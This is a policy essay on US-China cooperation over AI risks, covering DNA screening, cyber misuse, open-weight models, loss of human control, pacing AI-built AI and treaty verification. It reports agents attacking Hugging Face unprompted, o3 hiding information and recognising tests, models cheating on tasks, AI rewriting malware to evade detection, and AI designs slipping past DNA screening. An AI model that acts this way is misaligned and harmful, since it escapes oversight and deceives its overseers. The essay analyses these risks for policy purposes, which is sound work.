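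One such rule would require companies that sell custom DNA to check each order against known dangerous sequences, and to check who is buying. Screening is a weakest-link problem. Even if companies with 80% of the world market screen their orders, a terrorist would look for one of the others. Strict American screening does not protect Americans if a group can order the DNA and start an outbreak abroad. The United States has also not closed the gaps in its own DNA screening, as the physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (2026).

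AI also makes screening harder. The review of biosecurity evidence cites research in which AI agents did better than the median expert on a task that involved evading screening. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's designs either got past the checks or would have worked, but the model could not consistently achieve both. Screening therefore still appears useful, but companies will have to update it as models improve. The United States and China could each test whether their own companies catch disguised orders, then compare results without exchanging the designs that got through.

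Another candidate for cooperation is testing models before release. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares this to crash tests for cars. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder said its results were similar to his company's. The two countries should therefore be able to discuss methods. Singer would keep specialist biological knowledge out of the exchange.

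Common standards matter because users can switch models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an online platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. In May 2026, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better able to escape immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator changed the platform to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse, and the virus research continued.

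A lax release in one country can also lower standards in another. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers ran a small trial before its release to test whether it would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 already did. They considered the result, among other things, when judging how much risk Beam would add. The trial covered one pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant.

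Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable for a single developer, since withholding help that people can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But if every developer may release a model 10% more helpful to an attacker than the most helpful one already available, ten such releases in a row would multiply the help by 2.6. A fixed limit would prevent this only if it applied to both Chinese and American developers.

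Laboratory security includes controlling who can reach dangerous pathogens and how scientists handle them. In another case in Anthropic's report, a researcher spent weeks using the company's weakest models to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but an accident could start a pandemic. Anthropic thinks its models gave limited help, mostly clerical. It does not name the countries in any of its five cases or claim that the scientists meant harm. An advantage of laboratory safety rules is that they apply regardless of intent.

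States can reduce some of the damage alone. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), Britain's new lab will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in government money and company commitments. Better resilience could make an outbreak smaller, but Britain still has an interest in how carefully foreign laboratories and DNA companies work.

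### The treaty that could not see a weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 member states. The ban largely matched existing policy in the United States, where President Nixon had ended the offensive programme in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it through an organisation called Biopreparat. Most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, according to Anthropic, which cites Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russian president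 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

Some of the Soviet work involved smallpox and plague, which can spread back to the attacker's own population, so that danger does not guarantee restraint. Alibek said he had believed the United States was also cheating until he visited American sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. The security dilemma had helped sustain the Soviet programme after the American threat had ended.

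Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, use the Soviet record to argue against any such agreement with China. They argue that American law makes the United States keep its promises, while an authoritarian rival can ignore its own. This is a serious objection to relying on the convention to stop state programmes, but a weaker one to DNA screening, because a government that let its companies sell dangerous DNA to terrorists would gain no weapon and would put its own people at risk.

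On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work, and the convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

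AI could search scientific papers, satellite images and trade records for suspicious laboratories. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant laboratories in the world, five of them illegal, and the system flags 90% of the illegal ones and 1% of the others. It would list about 104 laboratories, four or five of them illegal. The list would be very useful to inspectors who had the right to visit all 104, but the convention gives no one that right. A system that learned from documents might also have missed much of Biopreparat, whose own scientists thought their work was innocent.

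### Mythos and the defenders' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Dodge and Hochberg note that the oldest had gone undetected for 27 years. Attackers who know of such a flaw can use it to break in, but the software's maker can also repair it. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their systems first.

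Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. American politics would have made granting it difficult, and the June export-control order soon made it harder. Access could have helped a Chinese bank find flaws in its own systems, but could also have helped Chinese spies find flaws in American ones.

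China still gets some of the benefits despite its exclusion. If a Glasswing member repairs a widely used operating system, Chinese users can install the update too. But software specific to China gets no such help. Updates also show attackers where the old flaw was, and Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit flaws before everyone has installed the repair.

Outside analysts thought the jump in ability was real but uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Progress since then has been less dramatic. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat it on the same kind of work.

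How long the defenders' head start lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it in October or early November 2026. But Mythos Preview had jumped seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open-weight models follow that trend, they will take 13 to 14 months to match it, until May or June 2027. Both results fall within Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months.

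### Spies and thieves

Governments are already using AI to hack one another. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work by itself, and about four of the break-ins succeeded, according to Dodge and Hochberg. They point out that three months earlier China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. (They also disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that describes this campaign.)

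Russia appears to be involved as well as China. Anthropic says that hackers whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Criminals use AI agents too. Suspected members of a group called ShinyHunters broke into one software company and took data from about 200 of its customers, then used AI agents to collect login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

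The cases a company chooses to publish are again a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Anthropic concludes from these cases that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. A government accused of breaking an agreement can therefore more plausibly blame a criminal.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese and American officials both worry about AI-assisted attacks, and more so since Mythos. But officials who worry about being hacked may still be unwilling to stop hacking others. Jeannette Chu, one of the former American officials Chow quotes, supports talks with China partly because they would help the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials presumably see similar opportunities.

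### Which cyber rules could last

Rival states are more likely to keep a rule that prohibits something they have little use for. The table applies this idea from the five-question test to six possible rules.

| Rule | What a government gives up | Can others see a breach? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI hacking tools from criminals | little, unless it uses criminals as helpers | partly | good while relations hold |
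| Do not disable hospitals | very little | the damage, but not always who caused it | good |
| Do not disable power grids in peacetime | a threat it may want in a crisis | the damage, but not hidden access | fair |
| Do not steal trade secrets to help companies | a source of technology | some thefts, but rarely their purpose | poor without pressure |
| Do not spy on governments | intelligence that it relies on | seldom | very poor |
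| Do not build AI that finds software flaws | its own defences as well as attacks | no | very poor |

Lists of targets that hackers should spare often include both hospitals and power grids, but attacking a power grid offers a greater military advantage. For example, cutting power near a port could delay a fleet. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American infrastructure networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future crisis. China denied involvement. In 2015, both countries had endorsed a UN expert group's rule that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but hidden access does not violate this rule until someone uses it to cause damage.

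Rules against criminals have worked better, but the cooperation they depend on is fragile. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation on such cases collapsed. Russia had given up little to make the arrests and lost little when it stopped cooperating. A rule that requires governments to police their own hackers must keep benefiting both sides, for example by giving them information about attacks on their own banks.

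The United States and China both have large banking systems and many hospitals that criminals can attack, so they have more reason than Russia did to keep such an arrangement going. They could exchange technical traces of criminal attacks and methods for stopping models from helping with such attacks, without having to reveal how their spies work. Singer similarly wants talks to focus on misuse that neither government can contain alone.

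### The test of 2015

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The agreement is the best test of whether the two countries can keep a narrow cyber rule, though it did not mention AI. It did not restrict ordinary espionage. American officials had long said that their spies did not steal for American companies, so by their account the United States gave up nothing. China had more to give up, but it wanted to avoid sanctions that the United States had been preparing before Xi's visit.

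In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by groups it linked to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and American pressure, such as the Justice Department's charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The company could also count only the break-ins it detected, so fewer but stealthier attacks would have produced a similar fall in its figures.

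The improvement did not last. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. By November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, although he thought it had reduced hacking at first. A month later, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that ran from 2006 to 2018 and hit dozens of companies.

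American pressure probably reduced the theft, with the agreement giving China a respectable way to respond. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods partly because of technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint. Cheating was also easy to excuse, because the rule depended on what the thief did with a stolen secret. The espionage campaign of November 2025 is hard to classify for the same reason. Stealing a chemical company's files to help a Chinese competitor would violate the agreement, but stealing them for military intelligence would not.

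A rule that puts certain targets off limits would be clearer. If a hacker destroys a hospital's patient records, people can see the damage without knowing what the hacker intended. This makes it easier to judge whether a government has kept a promise to spare hospitals than whether it has kept the 2015 promise. Both governments would also give up less by promising to spare hospitals.

### Open-weight models

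Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company holds records of its use, and much of what is known about the model's misuse comes from them. The company can also change what users get. According to Anthropic, when its Fable 5 model detects a request about hacking, for example, the weaker Opus 4.8 takes over. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users ask or stop them from removing its safeguards. A group in one country can download a model made in another and use it to attack a third.

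Closed models do not fully prevent misuse, as the platform that returned within days shows, but their developers can ban accounts. Developers cannot do this when people run open-weight models on their own systems. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of its competitors' open-weight models, found that a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software was also running another model on an internal network. Banning the researcher's Claude account did not cut off access to that model.

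Both governments nevertheless support open-weight models. China wants other countries and its own industries to build on Chinese technology, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and free models spread faster than ones that customers must pay to use. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 credited open models with "geostrategic value" and promised to encourage them, presumably so that foreign companies would build on American models instead. A government that restricted its own developers would lose some of that influence to its rival.

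Publishing a model that finds software flaws also has safety benefits. A small hospital, or a Chinese bank that Glasswing turned away, can use it to repair its own systems. Defenders can sometimes install a software fix within days, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and produce even when scientists know exactly what they are fighting. An open-weight model that helps people make pathogens would therefore favour attackers more than one that helps them hack.

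Casper's proposal that the two countries cooperate on overseeing the most capable open-weight models looks most promising for biology. Developers could leave the most dangerous material out of each model's training, test the model, and still publish it with its other abilities. Few customers need a model that can troubleshoot work on smallpox, so Chinese companies would lose little business. Removing hacking ability would be much harder, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and programming is a large part of what customers want from these models.

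## Loss of human control over advanced AI

Rules against bioterrorism and criminal hacking assume that some person wants to do harm. Loss of control needs no such person. It means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its servers:

- In a case of misuse, a criminal tells the agent to lock a hospital's files and it obeys.
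- In an ordinary malfunction, the agent deletes files by mistake, and staff switch it off and restore a backup.
- In a loss of control, the agent spreads to other companies' machines in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, and staff cannot find every copy.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 met half of this definition. Nobody had told them to attack the company, but people contained the attack within about a week.

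### A loss that neither rival could use

Rival states can gain by stealing each other's secrets, but neither gains from an AI system that no one controls. If such a system did catastrophic damage, both would lose about equally, so even states that care a great deal about relative gains should want to prevent it.

Neither the United States nor China can protect itself from this risk alone. If American and Chinese laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system badly enough to ruin both countries, the combined risk would be 9.75%. If the United States made its own laboratories perfectly safe, it would still face the 5% risk from China's.

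Smaller failures would harm countries less evenly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The country that relied more on the affected infrastructure would lose more.

The pathogen comparison in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) fits well with the loss that countries would share if humans lost control of advanced AI, but less well with their incentives. No government becomes richer or stronger by keeping smallpox in circulation, whereas the AI systems most likely to escape control are also the most useful, so limits would apply where a lead over other countries is most valuable.

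AI that speeds up AI research makes this worse. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and AI doubles the speed of American research but not Chinese research. A year later, the American lead will be 18 months, the time China would need at its own pace to reach the same point. A rule against such research would require the leader to give up that growing lead and the follower its best chance of closing the gap.

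Barnett thinks the temptation may be especially strong for models that automate research, because they are less obviously dangerous than models that can directly cause a disaster. A government also cannot easily undo the decision to build one. The best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so a state that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove to its rival that no copy remained.

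### AI research at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that without AI the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level.

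The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tests had clear answers, which research questions often lack. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

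Other measures of the speed-up are weaker. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge such effects accurately. Counting lines of code can also mislead. If programming takes up half of a research project's time, an AI that did it instantly would only double the project's speed, however much code it wrote. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this relationship between code and research, though some colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

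Faster AI research is not in itself a loss of human control. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Amodei's view that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could soon become capable of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from the same findings that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human in the loop, may be less than a year away. He calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on a trend that is about a year old and uncertain by a factor of more than two.

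### Models that disobey

A fast-improving system is dangerous only if it also does things people don't want. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that current models sometimes do, but rates from controlled tests are more informative. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, in 13% of their tests. Training against this behaviour reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

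*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that measures how often models cheat on various tasks. Cheating on a task falls far short of resisting every attempt to switch a system off, which no public evidence shows a model doing outside a test. Amodei's forecast assumes that a future swarm would be as misaligned as the one in July and far more capable, and he may be underestimating how much developers have learned since then.

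In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why some people think the risk is small

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against this fear in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI system's abilities give it power only when people connect it to something important. They say organisations do this slowly, and usually after the system has performed well in less important work, where a system that pursued strange goals would tend to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on familiar engineering controls, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs,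 and on making society more resilient. They think restricting who can build AI would concentrate power and leave everyone more fragile.

The Medicare and Hugging Face cases count against part of this argument, because the agents reached outside computers before anyone had decided to trust them there. But ordinary security measures ended the attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their claim about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which adopt new models immediately and give them valuable work. If the danger begins inside one of these companies, slow adoption by hospitals and banks protects people less.

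Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risk very small, while Mowshowitz thinks that self-improvement at this speed would probably kill everyone. They are looking at the same METR report, so they disagree mostly about whether safety methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones, which no experiment on today's models can settle.

### Red lines and tests

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, endorsed a list of red lines. One would ban AI that can replicate or upgrade itself “without explicit human approval and assistance”, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). Another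 would bar any system from unduly increasing its own power and influence.

The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from an organisation that supported the meeting, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

Later that year in Venice, the group addressed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that developers prove to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body would set common standards, and countries could refuse market access to developers that ignored them. Putting the burden of proof on developers is sensible when they know the most about their systems, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a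 very capable model will never behave in a particular way.

Testing is the more practical version. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for loss of control, automated research, and cyber and biological risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Tests before release would come too late for a model that helps build its successor, because a company can use the model this way without ever releasing it. As *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains, Amodei's later proposal therefore includes risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and lets testers block both training and release.

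### The call to pace development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask anyone to use such tools yet. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

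Amodei went further on 12 September and called for developers to slow down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries then agree on common limits, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

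The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours, Parekh reports. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slower race might need fewer of, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The critics have quite different complaints:

- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company he thinks is winning.
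- Others, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.
- Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement but considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even Anthropic's idea of good practice falls far short of what the danger requires.

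On 30 November Amodei answered some of this with a second essay and some voluntary steps. Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks “very substantial” for American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day despite the delay.

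Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period limits how many times a year one model can help to build the next. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 such steps, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. New generations now take months, so a 14-day wait changes little, but it would matter more if AI reduced the time between generations to a week. However, the wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so a company could try to avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count as an advance.

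*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordination with China but promises to maintain export controls, and the first essay says pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to dislike this plan, since agreeing to it would mean agreeing to remain behind.

### What China's government has said

China's official documents describe loss of control as a serious risk. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for ensuring that AI “always remains under human control”. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that future systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. These frameworks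 are guidance and do not legally bind companies.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi described the risks of AI as unprecedented and said the technology must be safe, reliable and controllable. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" (可控) often means that a system does not depend on foreign suppliers, and Chinese rules on AI also aim for political control over what it produces. An American negotiator might therefore interpret Xi's statement as a promise to keep advanced AI under human control, when it is partly about dependence on foreign suppliers such as Nvidia.

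The 2023 initiative also opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development. China has therefore linked human control to an equal right to develop, while Amodei links it to export controls. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the two governments' broader positions were moving apart by July. Both governments agree on the goal of keeping humans in control, but neither has said what it would stop its laboratories from doing.

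### What would count as human approval

Both states could agree that no AI system may improve its successors without human approval. This would be weaker than the Beijing red line, under which no system should even be *able* to do so. If Amodei is right about the near future, the Beijing wording would soon prohibit frontier models themselves. It also requires human assistance, so merely clicking “approve” on an AI's work would not satisfy it.

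Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Current models therefore already help improve their successors every day, and the rule's effect depends on what a person has to approve.

| What a person approves | What they could check | How a laboratory could empty the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each change to the code | a small edit | let reviewers approve edits they have not understood |
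| Each large training run | its plan, purpose and size | make the improvements in small experiments |
| Each new model before it does research | test results for that model | update the model in many small steps |
| The whole research programme, once a year | almost nothing | sign once and carry on |

Requiring a person to approve every edit would soon fail, even though it sounds safest. If a laboratory's AI agents proposed 5,000 edits a day and each took ten minutes to review, the laboratory would need about 100 full-time reviewers. If the agents proposed ten times as many, it would need about 1,000. The laboratory would probably give the reviewing to another AI system, or the reviewers would start trusting the edits because they were nearly always right.

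Requiring approval for large training runs and new models is more realistic because both are infrequent and leave records. For approval to be an effective check, a named person outside the research team would need the power to refuse, enough time to decide, and test results that did not come only from the model under review or closely related models. That person should also be able to explain what the AI had changed and why the change worked. If nobody in the laboratory could explain this, that would be a reason to refuse.

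Even this definition would probably permit most of what American and Chinese laboratories do now, since people still decide when to train a model and what to use it for. The rule would be easy to accept now, because states would be giving up something they cannot yet do, but harder to keep once full automation is possible. If research with human approval ran at three times the old pace and research without it at ten times, a state that cheated for six months would make as much progress as in five years at the old pace, while its rival would make only a year and a half's worth. The temptation to break the agreement would therefore grow just as the rule began to matter.

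### How the rule does on the five questions

| Question | Answer for this rule | Does it depend on how likely disaster is? |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm hit all parties? | yes, if control is lost on a large scale | no, but the likelihood decides how much that matters |
| Would the rule cost little advantage? | little now, a great deal once AI can do the research alone | yes, since a lead is worth less if it may end in disaster |
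| Could they work on it without giving away secrets? | yes for approval procedures, no for the research itself | no |
| Could they see compliance, or would they comply anyway? | they could see little of it | yes, frightened states would comply anyway |
| Could the few states with leverage make it work? | yes for now | no |

METR's study shows how hard the questions about secrets and compliance are. Although Anthropic had invited the evaluators in, it thought most of their best evidence was too useful to competitors to publish. The company's own public account was also incomplete. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research “by a factor of 2”, but in its private report considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied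 a speed-up of 1.97. If a rule took effect at a factor of two, a government that read only the public version would not have known how close the company was to triggering it.

The two countries will also have less leverage once someone publishes an open-weight model that can automate research, because anyone who downloads it can then decide whether to require human approval.

An invented example shows how the incentive to cooperate depends on the likelihood of disaster. Suppose two states have a rule against unapproved AI research, and let *p* be the chance that such research in one country leads to a loss of control that harms each state by 100 units. If both states allow the research, each gains 2 from faster progress but faces roughly twice the risk, for a total of 2 − 200*p*. If both obey the rule, each gets 0, so both prefer the rule once *p* is above 1%. But a state that cheats while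 its rival obeys gains a lead worth 20, for a total of 20 − 100*p*, so it does better by cheating until *p* reaches 20%.

If the risk of losing control is below 1%, the two states have nothing to agree on. If it is above 20%, each would obey the rule without inspectors. Between 1% and 20%, both would want the rule but be tempted to break it. The 5% and 15% estimates that Roussel and colleagues discuss fall in this range, although they measure somewhat different things.

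Governments act on their own estimates of *p*. An American administration that calls the warnings a hoax presumably thinks *p* is very low. Chinese officials may think it is higher but still suspect that the rule is meant to keep China behind. A clearer definition of approval would not change either belief, but test results that both governments trusted might.

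## Cheating, verification and enforcement

Test results that both governments trusted would do little good if each still expected the other to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg are sure that China would, and think the United States should reject any agreement to limit AI. Their case has four premises:

1. China would cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies did not.
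2. Inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see.
3. Limits help the side that is behind, because China would speed up while everyone else slowed down.
4. The United States can do better alone. It and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them, and estimates of the half-life of this control range from five to ten years.

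Dodge and Hochberg draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when it is most needed. In Gray's view, countries that might go to war need arms control, but their hostility makes them refuse any limit that matters, while countries friendly enough to accept serious limits have little need for them.

Gray's claim is hard to test, because whenever two countries keep an agreement, one can say they were not really enemies. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests above ground. Both kept testing underground, so the ban did little to slow the arms race. This case fits well with a milder version of Gray's claim, that hostile states mostly agree on rules that require them to give up little. Timing may also matter, since uncertainty from domestic changes,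 such as a new leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### How far the premises hold

China may well cheat on a rule that goes against its interests, as it did on its 2015 promise about trade secrets. Better inspection would not have helped with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, because other governments knew about them and lacked the will to respond. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is stronger evidence that inspection matters, since nobody had the right to inspect it. Treaties with inspectors have done better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed over 1,800 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors verify this. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States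 withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

American law would bind American companies only while the United States stayed in the agreement. The greater danger is that the United States would stay in after other parties had stopped complying. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, argues that American governments avoid confronting violations in order to protect the arms control process, and keep honouring agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

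What people do with AI is hard to count, but chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Dodge and Hochberg's policy of denying China chips also depends on knowing where chips go. They admit that some chips get past the current controls. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. If governments can trace chips well enough to deny them to China, they can also trace many of them for a treaty.

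If both countries obeyed a mutual pause, the American lead would stay the same, so the pause would not by itself help China catch up. The United States would lose the chance to widen its lead, which could be a large sacrifice if AI is speeding up American research. But a leading country can also use negotiations to protect its advantages. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

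The premise about denying inputs is the hardest to judge, because Washington keeps finding new gaps to close. In November 2026 it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rules also require licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Even perfect controls would not prevent an accident in an American laboratory or recall an open-weight model. Controls could also make an agreement safer by giving the United States more time to respond if China broke it.

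The premises give much weaker grounds for rejecting modest agreements, such as a hotline for warning of AI accidents or an exchange of methods for testing models.

| Premise | Limit on development | Warning line | Exchange of test methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would cheat | strong where nobody can inspect | weak, unless a government takes silence as proof of safety | weak, because each side can try the methods itself |
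| Inspectors cannot count AI | strong for small sites and for research | does not apply | does not apply |
| Limits help the side behind | strong if the leader would otherwise pull away | does not apply | applies only to methods that also make models more capable |
| Denying inputs works better | partly, because denial leaks and runs out | does not apply, because Washington can do both | does not apply, for the same reason |

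### A dispute without a rule

Governments can accuse each other of cheating even without an agreed rule. Such accusations can arise over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In one Chinese project, researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to produce 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

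On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies routed requests through several channels to get unauthorised access, “likely with Chinese government awareness” (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusation. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained that the agencies had given no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

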